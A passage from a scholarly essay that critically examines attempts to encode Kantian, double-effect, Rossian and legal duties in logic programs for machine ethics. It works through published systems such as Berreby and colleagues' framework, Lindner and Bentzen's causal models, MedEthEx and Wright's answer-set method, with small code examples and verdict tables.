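Olson adds a default rule that a maxim is impermissible if it can't be proved permissible. But a maxim is permissible when no contradiction follows, so a machine with less background knowledge permits more. If it has none, nothing conflicts with the murder maxim, and murder is permissible. Olson's claim is therefore limited to cases where the system has enough background knowledge, but the test provides no way to tell when it does.

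Proving that there is no contradiction is also hard. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every set of first-order formulas, whether a contradiction follows. A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't. A machine can therefore confirm that an act is wrong but often can't confirm that it is permissible. If the programmer sets a time limit and treats unfinished searches as permission, the machine may permit a murder because it didn't find the contradiction in time. If the programmer treats them as prohibition, the machine may forbid a surgeon to operate.

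Olson states that a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save her life has a permissible maxim because no contradiction arises, but doesn't prove that none does. The usual way to prove this is to describe a model in which all the assumptions are true, which is what Nitpick searches for in Singh's system. Olson presents the logic only through rules of proof and leaves most of the work on models for later. Someone encoding the theory who needs reliable verdicts that a maxim is permissible could limit the language to a short, fixed list of people, acts and formulas, so that the search always ends.

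### Tennis on Sunday morning

Critics of Kant's test have long objected that it condemns harmless plans. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, someone plays tennis at ten on Sunday morning because other people are at church and the courts are empty. This plan stops working if everyone adopts it, as does a plan to shop early on Tuesdays.

Suppose Karli lives in a town with one court, and somebody else would also like to have it to themselves at that time. The main premise is that playing at a particular time gets you an empty court only if nobody else plays then. The verdict depends on where the user writes the time:

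| Maxim | Universal law | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `For(Does(karli, play(sunday10)), Empty(karli))` | Everyone who wants an empty court plays at some time | Permitted |
| `For(Does(karli, play(sunday10)), Empty(karli,sunday10))` | Everyone who wants an empty court at a particular time plays then | Forbidden |
| `For(Does(karli, playSunday10(court1)), Empty(karli))` | Everyone who wants an empty court plays at ten on Sunday | Forbidden |

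All three versions are natural ways to write down the same harmless plan. In the first, the time is a name in the act, so the algorithm replaces it with "some time", and the other player can come on Monday. In the second, the time is also part of the purpose, so under the law both players go to the court at ten on Sunday. Karli then wills both that playing will get her an empty court and that it won't, as in the murder proof. In the third, the time is part of the action's name, which the algorithm does not change.

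Kantians usually reply that the plan isn't a maxim. Pomona College's *Discussion of Kant's Cases* (2023) summarises Henry Allison's view that maxims are general policies, not decisions about specific actions. Sensen describes a similar approach, in which the tennis player should test something like "I want to develop my talents". Playing tennis at ten on Sunday is then one of many permissible ways to act on it. Olson's algorithm partly generalises the plan when it removes the time from the first version.

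Sensen finds this reply promising but raises two difficulties. Kant often states maxims in more specific terms, and if we adjust the level of generality until we get the verdicts we want, the categorical imperative no longer guides us. The Pomona College notes also question whether people who break rules think in such general terms, since they often tell themselves that it is "just this once".

McCarty's East Carolina University notes discuss another harmless plan, buying clockwork trains and never selling them. If nobody sold trains, nobody could buy any, so the plan seems to fail. McCarty solves this by testing buying and not selling separately, since everyone could do either one. Olson's logic happens to require this, because it allows only one act or omission in a maxim.

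Sensen's own answer is that Kant's test is about fairness. It is wrong to exempt yourself from a rule that you regard as objectively necessary. The tennis player doesn't think that everybody must be in church at ten, so she isn't exempting herself from anything. Similarly, a driver may take another route to avoid a traffic jam, but feeling superior to the people waiting doesn't entitle him to use the emergency lane.

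This explains well why the tennis plan is harmless, but it requires a way to identify the necessary rules. Sensen derives them from what every finite being needs, such as help from others and safety from being killed. The simplest way to encode this in Olson's logic would be to count only contradictions about being alive and ignore those about whether an act achieves its purpose. Karli could then play tennis no matter how the user wrote the time. But her false promise would also pass, unless the encoder added the ability to trust promises to the list of things everybody needs.

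## Encoding the ban on using people merely as means

Someone who thinks murder is wrong because of what it does to the victim, not because of a conflict in the murderer's plans, will want to encode Kant's Formula of Humanity. This requires defining both what it is to use a person as a means and what it is to treat that person as an end at the same time. The first is at least partly a matter of cause and effect, so a program may be able to detect it. The second is much harder to put into a rule.

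### A framework with four models

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, wrote a rule for the Formula of Humanity in ASP, alongside seven other ethical principles. They complained that earlier programs often had the moral answer built in. One of their examples bans intentional killing, but its programmer has to state, act by act, which acts are intentional killings. They wanted to shift the moral reasoning "from the programmer to the program itself", and divided it among four models:

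- The action model works out what happens after each act.
- The causal model records which events the act led to.
- The model of the Good says which events are good or bad, and by how much.
- The model of the Right permits or forbids each act.

The first two are meant to contain no ethics. Berreby and colleagues claim that consequentialist theories and deontological theories with a consequentialist element need a model of the Good, but that purely deontological theories don't. Ganascia's 2007 programs weren't divided this way. In Berreby and colleagues' program, a user can replace the model of the Good, rerun the program and see which verdicts change.

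Their test case is a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. These are the results for every 100 patients:

| Treatment | Cured | Dead | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

With Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients recover only because they receive organs from the 30 who died.

The Kantian rule is short. With plainer names, and without the labels for simulations and times, it amounts to this:

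```
forbidden(kant,A) :- act(A), leads_to(A,E),
                     involves(E), not aim(A,E).
permitted(kant,A) :- act(A), not forbidden(kant,A).
```

Here `leads_to(A,E)` means that act A leads to event E, and `involves(E)` means that E involves people. An act is impermissible if it leads to an event that involves people and is not one of the act's aims. Any other act is permissible. The programmer declares that the doctor's aim is to cure, and the rule then forbids all three treatments.

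Berreby and colleagues ran the case with two models of the Good. In the first, the only value is helpfulness, so each cure counts as 1 and each death as −1. Alpha scores −5, Beta 5 and Gamma 20, and act utilitarianism permits only Gamma. The second is based on the right to life. An event that involves people counts as good if it doesn't violate that right, so patients who stay ill add to the total. Alpha then scores 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40, and act utilitarianism permits only Alpha. The Kantian verdicts are the same under both models. This supports the claim about purely deontological theories, and the rule confirms it, since it doesn't refer to good, bad or weight.

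### Testing the Kantian rule by hand

The rule doesn't rank outcomes, but that isn't enough to make it Kantian. The deaths under Alpha and Beta are foreseen side effects, and nobody recovers because somebody else died. Under Gamma, the dead supply the organs. The rule forbids all three on the same grounds because it doesn't include a test for whether an event helps to bring about the aim. The causal model contains that information, but nothing in the rule represents a means.

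Suppose a fourth treatment cures 99 patients and leaves one unchanged. The published code represents staying ill as an event called `null`, which involves people. That event isn't the doctor's aim, so the rule forbids the treatment, even though the doctor hasn't used anyone.

This problem comes more from the description of the case than from the rule, which Berreby and colleagues explain as applying to acts that have an impact on someone. A programmer could fix it by deleting the line that makes `null` involve people. But the theory of rights uses the same predicate, so patients who stay ill would no longer count as good, and Alpha's score would fall from 60 to −5. This repair to the Kantian rule would therefore change the utilitarian verdict too. Whether a drug "involves" a patient it doesn't help is partly an ethical question, and the framework settles it in a model that is supposed to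 be free of ethics.

The rule also makes the opposite mistake. Suppose a poisoner gives 100 people a drug that kills them all, and killing them is his aim:

`aim(give(poison),kill(100,group(poison))).`

The only event that involves people is now an aim, so the rule permits the poisoning. The rule counts a person as an end whenever the agent wants what happens to that person, so murder victims also count as ends.

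A rule closer to Kant's wording would follow the causal chain one step further:

```
forbidden(means,A) :- act(A), leads_to(A,E1), leads_to(E1,E2),
                      involves(E1), aim(A,E2), not aim(A,E1).
```

This forbids an act if something that happens to people brings about the aim without being an aim itself. It forbids Gamma and permits Alpha, Beta and the fourth treatment. But it also permits the poisoning, and it ignores consent. Kant's lender cannot agree to what the borrower is doing to him. No predicate in the framework distinguishes patients who volunteer for a dangerous trial, knowing the odds, from patients who think they are taking vitamins.

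Berreby and colleagues say that their translation of the philosophical principles is only one of many possible. An extended version in French, *Cadre déclaratif modulaire de raisonnement éthique* (2018), redefines `involves` so that, as a first approximation, an event involves a person only if it is bad for that person. This solves the problem of the unchanged patient, but what is bad depends on the model of the Good. The Kantian rule therefore needs a model that purely deontological theories were supposed to do without, although the paper still classifies the rule as purely deontological.

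The change can affect verdicts. Suppose a treatment cures everybody, but the clinic has to publish the patients' names. If helpfulness is the only value in the program, the Kantian rule permits the treatment. If the programmer adds privacy as a value, the rule forbids it.

### Codes of conduct and double effect

The 2017 framework also has a rule for codes of conduct, which Berreby and colleagues illustrate with a ban on killing:

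`forbidden(conduct,A) :- act(A), leads_to(A,kill(N,G)).`

The rule forbids any act that leads to a killing, so it rules out the poisoning and the first three treatments but permits the fourth. Starting from a ban is legitimate, as with the Ten Commandments, but this is a strict reading of the rule's sources. One of them is the Declaration of Geneva, in which doctors promise "the utmost respect for human life", and few doctors would take that to forbid every risky operation that ends in a death.

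The framework's third deontological principle, the doctrine of double effect, goes back to Thomas Aquinas. It permits an act with both a good and a bad effect on four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing it. Like the Formula of Humanity, the doctrine objects to harming one person as a way of helping another. Berreby and colleagues encode it in three rules, which look like this in the same simplified notation:

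```
forbidden(double_effect,A) :- act(A), bad(A).
forbidden(double_effect,A) :- act(A), leads_to(A,E1), bad(E1),
                              leads_to(E1,E2), good(E2).
forbidden(double_effect,A) :- forbidden(cost_benefit,A).
```

The first rule forbids acts that are bad in themselves, the second forbids acts in which a bad event leads to a good one, and the third forbids acts whose bad consequences outweigh their good ones. As printed, the third rule would never apply, because it uses the name `benefitsCosts` for the cost-benefit principle, and no other rule defines that name. The published verdicts show that this is a slip. When helpfulness is the value, the program permits only Beta. Gamma fails the second rule because the deaths provide the organs, and Alpha can only have failed the third, because of its negative score. Under the right to life, Alpha's score is positive and the program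 permits it too.

The doctrine therefore needs a model of the Good, as Berreby and colleagues say, but the cost-benefit clause doesn't turn it into consequentialism, because the clause can only forbid acts, not make them permissible. *Cadre déclaratif modulaire de raisonnement éthique* illustrates the difference with a runaway trolley that will kill five people. The agent can divert it onto a track where it will kill two, or push one man off a bridge into its path. Act utilitarianism permits only the push. The double effect rules permit only the diversion, although it kills one more person.

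The encoding is weaker on intention. Berreby and colleagues assume that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it, so none of their rules checks what the agent intends. Suppose a doctor chooses Beta because he wants 25 of his patients dead, and the 30 cures give him an excuse. The deaths don't cause the cures and the score is positive, so the rules permit his choice, even though the doctrine clearly forbids it.

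Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, represent intention directly, using a modal logic with an operator for what an agent intends. An act passes if nothing forbids it, its net utility exceeds a threshold, the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect is a means to a good one. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but the second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever possible. Only the first car complies with the doctrine, although both do the same thing and have the same utilities. The doctor who wants his patients dead would also fail this test. But applying the test requires knowing what the system intends, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that nobody can verify a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs.

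They simulated two trolley cases, each with two people on the track. Each death counted as −1 and the threshold was 0.5. Diverting the trolley towards one person passed every condition, while pushing that person in front of it failed only the condition about means, so the conditions on intention made no difference in these simulations. In both cases, the programmers had written in an obligation to save the two people, from which the program derived the agent's intention to save them.

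Their test for a means is to delete every statement that mentions anything involved in the bad effect, then see whether the good effect still happens. (The printed formula keeps those statements and deletes the others, but the explanation makes the intention clear.) Diverting the trolley still saves the other two if you delete the person on the side track, but if you delete the person on the bridge, there is nobody to push and the two die.

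The test goes wrong when both effects happen to the same person. Suppose a drug gives Alice a rash and then cures her. Deleting every statement about Alice also deletes her cure, so the rash counts as a means and the program forbids the drug. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the definition becomes unintuitive when two events share an object.

In *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira instead test whether the agent would still have achieved the goal if the bad effect had not occurred. This gives the right answer about Alice, since she would have recovered even without the rash.

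### Lindner and Bentzen's causal models

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant’s Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, rely on the same kind of test. In their models, one thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The modeller lists the possible acts, their consequences and the people concerned, and writes an equation for what brings about each consequence. The modeller also lists the goals of each act and records whom each act or consequence affects, and whether for better or worse. Lindner and Bentzen then define the terms in Kant's formula:

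| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Treating someone as an end | At least one goal of the act affects the person positively, and no goal affects them negatively |
| Treating someone as a means, Reading 1 | The act, or something it causes, affects the person and is a cause of one of the goals |
| Treating someone as a means, Reading 2 | The act, or anything it causes, affects the person |

An act is permissible if the agent also treats as an end everyone he treats as a means. The effect on someone treated as a means can be good or bad.

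In one of their examples, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy when she sees how thrilled Alice is. Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness. The model has two equations:

```
alice_happy := give_flowers
celia_happy := alice_happy
```

The verdict follows in four steps:

1. Giving the flowers makes Alice happy, which affects her positively.
2. Celia would not be happy if Alice weren't, so Alice's happiness is a cause of Bob's goal. Bob treats Alice as a means on both readings.
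3. Bob's only goal affects Celia and not Alice, so he does not treat Alice as an end.
4. The act is impermissible.

If Bob also wants Alice to be happy, `alice_happy` becomes one of his goals and the act is permissible. The outcome is the same in both versions, so this encoding can't be ranking outcomes. Lindner and Bentzen point out that utilitarianism and double effect would permit the flowers either way. The French version of the 2017 framework would too, because nothing bad happens to Alice.

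The two readings differ over side effects. In the 2017 conference version of the paper, Bentzen and Lindner apply them to a trolley that will kill five people unless the agent pulls a lever to divert it towards one. Reading 1 permits pulling the lever, because the one person's death doesn't help to save the five. Reading 2 forbids it, because pulling the lever leads to that person's death and the goal doesn't benefit them. Both readings permit doing nothing. Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to what people ordinarily mean by using someone, and Reading 2 is closer to what some people expect of a Kantian. They leave the choice to the modeller.

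Their definitions also apply to the doctor's treatments and the two additional cases. The table assumes that the doctor's goals are the cures that actually happen and that staying ill doesn't count as being affected. The value used for the double effect rule is helpfulness.

| Encoding | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | 99 cured, 1 unchanged | Poisoning in order to kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Kantian rule | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
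| 2017 ban on killing | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 2017 double effect rule | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Lindner and Bentzen, Reading 1 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Lindner and Bentzen, Reading 2 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

Reading 1 best identifies the treatment that uses people. It also forbids the poisoning, because the poisoner's goal affects his victims negatively. But its verdicts depend on how the modeller lists the goals, since the definition of treating someone as an end doesn't require the agent to achieve them. A doctor would naturally say that he hopes to cure each of his patients. If the modeller lists a cure for every patient as a goal, including those who will die, the doctor treats all 100 as ends, and both readings permit all three treatments,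 even Gamma.

### Benefit in place of consent

In Lindner and Bentzen's formalization, an agent treats a person as an end if that person benefits from the agent's goal. This permits Bob to have his leg amputated to survive, which the doctrine of double effect, strictly applied, would forbid because the harm is a means. But it would also permit a surgeon to amputate the leg after Bob had refused the operation, because the equation, the effects on Bob and the goal, which benefits him, would all be the same.

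A taxi passenger has the opposite problem. She uses the driver, so one of her goals must be that he earns money. Lindner and Bentzen accept this, and add that someone who defends herself against a murderer must also aim for him to stay out of jail. They present these cases as evidence of how demanding Kant's principle is, but much of the demand comes from their definition. On the usual Kantian account, the passenger may use the driver because he can agree to the arrangement, whether or not she cares about his income.

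The murderer at the door raises the same difficulty. The householder's lie saves his friend by misleading the murderer. If the modeller records that being misled affects the murderer, then the householder treats him as a means on both readings. Saving the friend doesn't benefit the murderer, so the lie is impermissible. Kant reached the same verdict in 1797, but for a different reason, since he held that the lie does not wrong the murderer. The verdict is also easy to reverse. If the householder also wants to keep the murderer out of prison, he treats both of them as ends and may lie.

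Olson objects that Lindner and Bentzen base moral evaluation on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". Their treatment of suicide supports this criticism. Bob is in great pain and wants to kill himself to escape it. Lindner and Bentzen make his death the goal and argue that death can't benefit him, because it destroys him, so he doesn't treat himself as an end and the suicide is impermissible. But Bob wants relief. If a modeller makes relief from pain the goal and records that it affects Bob positively, the suicide becomes permissible. The definitions don't determine which model to use, so someone who already knows that Kant condemned suicide can choose the one that matches Kant's view.

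Olson's own system also relies on facts that a user supplies, such as how lenders respond to false promises. Observation can help settle those facts, but it helps much less in deciding whether death can benefit someone in pain, or whether a lie affects a murderer in a morally relevant way.

Lindner and Bentzen call their interpretation of Kant a rational reconstruction. They say they aim to show that it is useful for machine ethics, not "to get close to a correct interpretation of Kant", so a departure from Kant isn't necessarily a failure of their project. But the rule is named `KantianHumanityPrinciple` in their Python library, and a programmer who imports it won't see that disclaimer.

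### Helping as many people as possible

Both readings permit Bob to let Alice drown when he could easily rescue her, because he isn't using her for anything. Kant thought we also have a positive duty to further other people's ends. Lindner and Bentzen add a "meritorious principle" to represent this duty, under which the agent should choose a permissible act whose goals positively affect the most people. Rescuing Alice has a goal that benefits one person and refraining has no goal, so Bob must rescue her.

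The principle can't override the ban on using people merely as means, because it applies only to acts that the ban permits. Nozick's theory also maximises within a constraint. Saptawijaya and Pereira use the same order in a program for double effect. A hard constraint removes every option that involves intentional killing, and a preference then selects the remaining option with the best overall consequences. They describe the first step as deontological and the second as utilitarian.

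The meritorious principle has the form of that second step, since it puts the permissible acts on a single scale and requires one from the top. What it counts, though, is not what a utilitarian would count:

- It ignores the size of the benefit. If Bob can either rescue Alice or give flowers to two friends in order to make them both happy, he must give the flowers.
- It counts goals, whether or not the agent achieves them. A hopeless attempt to rescue two people therefore ranks above a certain rescue of one.

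A programmer could fix both problems by weighting each benefit by its size and probability. The agent would then maximise expected benefit within a constraint, which is a more sensible policy but even less like Kant's.

The more basic mismatch is that Kant's duty to help leaves people some choice about when and how much to help, while the meritorious principle leaves a choice only between tied acts. Under that principle, Bob could never spend an evening reading for his own pleasure if he could do something for two other people instead. Lindner and Bentzen have some support in Kant's remark, which they quote, that everyone should try to further the ends of others "as far as he can". But a duty to adopt other people's ends is a duty to have certain goals over time, and their models describe one choice at a time. To encode this duty, a programmer would have to record the agent's acts across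 many choices and forbid a policy of never helping. Someone who only wants to encode the ban can leave out the meritorious principle, because none of the other definitions depends on it.

Lindner and Bentzen also discuss a case that neither the ban nor the meritorious principle can handle. Bob has the talent to become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. According to Kant, Bob has a duty to develop his talent. In the model, Bob uses nobody by being lazy, and he is the only person who benefits from either choice, so the two acts tie. A modeller could get Kant's verdict by adding people who would enjoy Bob's paintings. Lindner and Bentzen reject this solution because Kant says that Bob owes the duty to himself, and they leave the case unsolved.

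## Resolving conflicts of duty without adding up scores

In Lindner and Bentzen's account, the duty to help never conflicts with the ban on using people merely as means, but other theories contain duties that do conflict. If keeping a promise would let somebody come to harm, for example, whoever encodes the theory has to specify which duty takes priority, or who decides.

The philosopher W. D. Ross built his ethics around conflicts between duties. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) lists his seven duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do as much good as possible, cause as little harm as possible, and develop one's own talents. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it holds unless a stronger duty overrides it on that occasion. The duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good, so we may not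 kill one person to save five. Beyond that, Ross gives no formula for weighing duties and leaves the decision to judgement.

Anderson and colleagues admire the list but think its lack of a formula for resolving conflicts is a serious defect. One duty can make an act right while another makes it wrong, and people can rationalise whatever they want to do by declaring the duty that favours it the most important. Their earlier program, JEREMY, had a formula because it was utilitarian. It multiplies a score for each person's pleasure or displeasure by its likelihood and adds up the results. But they thought utilitarianism could justify killing one person to save five, so they turned to systems with several duties. Dyoub and colleagues describe four of these. W.D. follows Ross's theory, MedEthEx advises on medical dilemmas, EthEl reminds elderly patients to take their medication, and GenEth extracts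 principles for a range of autonomous systems.

### Four patients who refuse treatment

MedEthEx deals with a patient who has refused a recommended treatment. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties matter: preventing harm, benefiting the patient and respecting the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores how well each act satisfies each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for full satisfaction, and says which act is right. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases, with the scores below in the order harm, benefit, autonomy:

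| Case | Try again | Accept | Right act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Antibiotic:** long-standing religious beliefs lead a patient to refuse a drug that would probably save his life | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept |
| **Virus:** false rumours lead a patient to refuse a drug that would ease some symptoms | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept |
| **Cancer:** a patient who has convinced himself that he is healthy refuses a few more months of life | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again |
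| **Growth:** a depressed patient refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring growth | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again |

Accepting a patient's refusal scores 2 for autonomy only if the decision is fully autonomous, meaning the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Otherwise it scores 1.

In the antibiotic case, trying again totals 3 and accepting totals −2, so a program that added up the scores would give the wrong answer. Weighting the duties doesn't help. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. To get the antibiotic case right, 3*a* must be greater than 4(*h* + *b*). To get the cancer case right, *h* + *b* must be greater than *a*. Together these imply that 3*a* is greater than 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight. Dyoub and colleagues report that MedEthEx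 picks the act with the greatest weighted sum, but no such sum fits the cases it was trained on. Anderson and colleagues themselves say that linear weights aren't expressive enough.

Ranking the three duties in a fixed order fails on the same two cases. Autonomy has to come first for the doctor to accept the refusal of the antibiotic, but it can't come first if the doctor should try again with the cancer patient.

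MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming instead. In this kind of machine learning, software searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The program subtracts one act's scores from the other's and learns how large the differences must be. One act is preferable to another if its lead on each duty meets the minimums in at least one row of this table:

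| Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | 3 |
| −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 1 | Any | −2 |
| Any | 3 | −2 |

For the antibiotic, subtracting the scores for trying again from the scores for accepting the refusal gives −4 for harm, −4 for benefit and 3 for autonomy. These differences satisfy the top row, which sets no limit on harm or benefit. Subtracting the other way gives 4, 4 and −3, which satisfies no row because none allows an autonomy difference as low as −3. The doctor should therefore accept the refusal.

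In words, the doctor should try again only if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or sacrifice a major benefit. There are 18 possible combinations of scores in this dilemma, and the rule favours accepting in 11 of them and trying again in seven. A priority list gives the same 18 verdicts if it divides the duties more finely:

1. Respect a fully autonomous decision.
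2. Prevent harm.
3. Secure a major benefit.
4. Respect a decision that is not fully autonomous.

The learned rule and this list can give different results outside the original dilemma. Suppose a patient is happy to take either of two drugs, one that would prevent severe harm and another that would greatly improve his quality of life. The first drug leads by 4 on harm and trails by 4 on benefit, with autonomy equal. The first drug is preferable to the second by the table's third row, but the second is preferable to the first by its last row. The priority list recommends the first. Anderson and colleagues expected to revise the rule as new cases came in, and planned to test it on other dilemmas involving these duties. Anyone reusing the rule should first check whether it can make each of two acts preferable to the other.

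### What happens to Ross's judgement

Anderson and colleagues defend their method by appealing to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which one moves back and forth between principles and particular cases, adjusting them until they fit. MedEthEx generalises from cases on which ethicists agree, and further cases can correct it. This is a reasonable way to treat Ross, who thought that the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are "the data of ethics" (quoted in Hooker and Kim). An encoding of Kant's universal law test should not take verdicts as premises, but doing so is easier to justify in an encoding of Ross.

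MedEthEx also keeps several features of Ross's theory. It has more than one duty, any of them can be overridden, and harm counts for more than benefit. It only advises, so the doctor still makes the decision, and Anderson and colleagues say that an adviser can pass the hardest cases to its user. But Ross expects a person to finish by weighing the duties afresh in each case, whereas the program settles in advance how they balance in all cases of the same type.

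Scoring the cases also takes judgement. If somebody decided that the religious patient's belief was an irrational fear, accepting his refusal would score 1 for autonomy instead of 2. That one-point difference would be enough for the program to advise the doctor to try again, with no change in what it had learned. Hooker and Kim dispute a score in another case, where a patient doesn't want to take a pill on time and a machine must decide whether to notify a supervisor. The Andersons score notifying as a violation of autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree, because notifying doesn't by itself interfere with anything the patient plans to do. Training on more verdicts won't show who is right, because the scores are an input to the training.

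Hooker and Kim's best-known objection is less successful. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which benefits 10,000 shareholders. They say the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, but only at −2 if there were one shareholder. This is a good objection to a program that adds up scores, but MedEthEx's learned rule works differently. If jailing her scores −2 for autonomy and refusing scores 2, the difference of 4 decides the matter by itself, however many shareholders there are.

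They also doubt that ethicists' intuitions deserve this much trust. Experiments suggest that morally irrelevant cues sway people's intuitions, and Hooker and Kim argue that professional ethicists do no better. Their evidence about professionals is indirect because, as they acknowledge, the review they cite is about whether ethicists behave consistently with their beliefs. They have a stronger argument about cases where ethicists disagree. The Andersons don't want machines to decide such cases, but a machine makes a choice even when it does nothing.

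### Learning rules from a chatbot's answers

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, used inductive logic programming without scores. They wanted a customer service chatbot to follow a company's code of ethics, which says things like "be honest" without explaining what that requires. A trainer enters customers' questions and the chatbot's answers, describes each answer and labels it unethical or not. The software revises its rules after each case:

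| Training case | Label | An answer is unethical if |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | Unethical | It is an answer |
| Makes a claim supported by evidence | Not unethical | It lacks supporting evidence |
| Exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | (unchanged) |
| Exploits emotions without spreading a false belief | Not unethical | It lacks supporting evidence, or it spreads a false belief |

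After one case, the program labels every answer unethical. It improves quickly, and the method's main attraction is that anyone can read the rules. Reading them also shows that the program didn't learn what the team intended, which was that manipulating customers through fear or sadness is wrong. Because the fourth case is labeled "not unethical", the rules don't prohibit exploiting emotions, and the chatbot may frighten customers as long as it has evidence and spreads no false beliefs. Either the label was a mistake or the intended principle was too broad. The software can't determine which, because it treats labels as correct.

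### Listing the exceptions and letting a court choose

Wright, who criticised Ganascia for deciding conflicts through his own encoding choices, proposes that the program should only list the consistent ways of making exceptions to the conflicting rules. A legitimate public authority, such as a court or legislature, should then choose one.

Wright's main example is a killing that meets the legal definitions of both murder and self-defence. In simplified notation, the program is:

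```
permitted(A) :- self_defence(A), not qual(r1,A).
qual(r1,A)   :- act(A), not permitted(A).
forbidden(A) :- murder(A), not qual(r2,A).
qual(r2,A)   :- act(A), not forbidden(A).
:- permitted(A), forbidden(A).
ruling :- permitted(A).
ruling :- forbidden(A).
:- not ruling.
```

Here `qual(r1,A)` means that the self-defence rule has an exception for act A, and `qual(r2,A)` means the same for the murder rule. Each rule applies unless it has an exception, and it has an exception if it doesn't apply. The solver can therefore try both possibilities for each rule. Suppose someone attacked me, I retreated, and I then shot and killed him intentionally. There are four combinations:

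| | Murder rule applies | Murder rule has an exception |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-defence rule applies** | Removed (permitted and forbidden) | Shooting permitted |
| **Self-defence rule has an exception** | Shooting forbidden | Removed (no ruling) |

Two answer sets remain, one for each way of resolving the conflict. (Wright's comments on the output describe them the wrong way round.) The common law treats a killing in self-defence as justified, so Wright adds a permanent exception to the murder rule:

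`forbidden(A) :- murder(A), not qual(r2,A), not self_defence(A).`

Only the answer set that permits the shooting now remains. The rule keeps its general exception, so a later case can reopen the question. For example, Wright supposes that I didn't retreat, but was so terrified that I didn't know what I was doing. A new rule that excuses insane people conflicts with the murder rule, so the solver again returns two answer sets and the court has another decision to make.

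Some systems resolve such conflicts automatically by preferring the more specific rule, as Ganascia once proposed for tactful software secretaries. Wright objects that the more specific rule shouldn't always take priority. Suppose that killers should be punished, that all soldiers are killers, and that soldiers should not be punished. The rule about soldiers is more specific, but it shouldn't protect a soldier whose killings were war crimes. Courts have elaborate rules about which law takes priority, and Wright doesn't want programmers to replace them.

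The method can also represent a duty that has no exceptions. Following the legal reading of Kant's essay on lying, Wright tests a duty to testify truthfully against two rules, one that permits lying to prevent harm and one that requires it. Of the eight ways to assign exceptions to these three rules, three survive, in which lying is forbidden, permitted or required. To represent Kant's own view, Wright removes the `not qual` condition from the duty of truthfulness. The solver then has to make exceptions to any rule that conflicts with that duty.

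### An option missing from the list

The court's choice can be no better than the list it receives. Wright also encodes a trolley driver who can stay on course and kill five people or turn and kill one. Wright holds that the law may settle this dilemma either way, provided it follows due process. But all three of the published program's answer sets forbid staying on course. One also forbids turning, another permits it, and the third contains no ruling on it.

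The encoding explains both oddities. The murder rule allows exceptions only for acts, and the facts record turning as an act but staying on course as inaction. Another rule turns inaction into an act where there is a prior duty, but the facts include no such duty. A court using this list would never see the option of letting the driver stay on course. The answer set with no ruling on turning remains because the program requires only one ruling in total, and the ban on staying on course provides it. Requiring a ruling on each act, with `:- act(A), not ruling(A).`, would remove that answer set. Wright accuses Pereira and Saptawijaya of tailoring their trolley programs to produce the results they wanted. These gaps look accidental, but they have a similar effect.

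The authority Wright describes also can't be present when a machine has to act. Wright suggests that a complete system might include other controls that select an answer set when necessary, but those controls would need some way of choosing. In another of Wright's examples, a self-driving car must hit either five people crossing a highway illegally or one motorcyclist. Where makers are liable regardless of fault, Wright expects them to program the car to hit the motorcyclist, because one death costs less to compensate than five. Where the victims' own fault bars compensation, the car will hit the five. Legitimate authorities set the liability rule in both places, but the car is still minimising a total cost, as a solver does with weak constraints.

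### Duties that a court can enforce

Wright limits the method to what Kant calls duties of right, which others may legitimately force us to fulfil and which concern only outward conduct. I fulfil a contract equally well whether I act out of respect for my promise or fear of a lawsuit. Ethical duties also concern our reasons for acting, which nobody else can force us to adopt. Wright argues that duties of right have priority because ethical duties can't be enforced in this way, and because no private person has the authority to settle everyone's rights when they conflict.

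*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, a shorter statement of the position, argues that duties of right are practical for machines because they have to be precise, which should make them easier to encode, and because a machine can comply with them without free will or any particular motive. It also offers a new reading of Kant's claim that duties can't collide. Kant allowed that *grounds* of obligation may conflict, which sounds much like Ross, but he called a collision of obligations inconceivable. On the new reading, justice requires lawmakers to make duties consistent, so a program may describe a conflict as long as somebody then resolves it.

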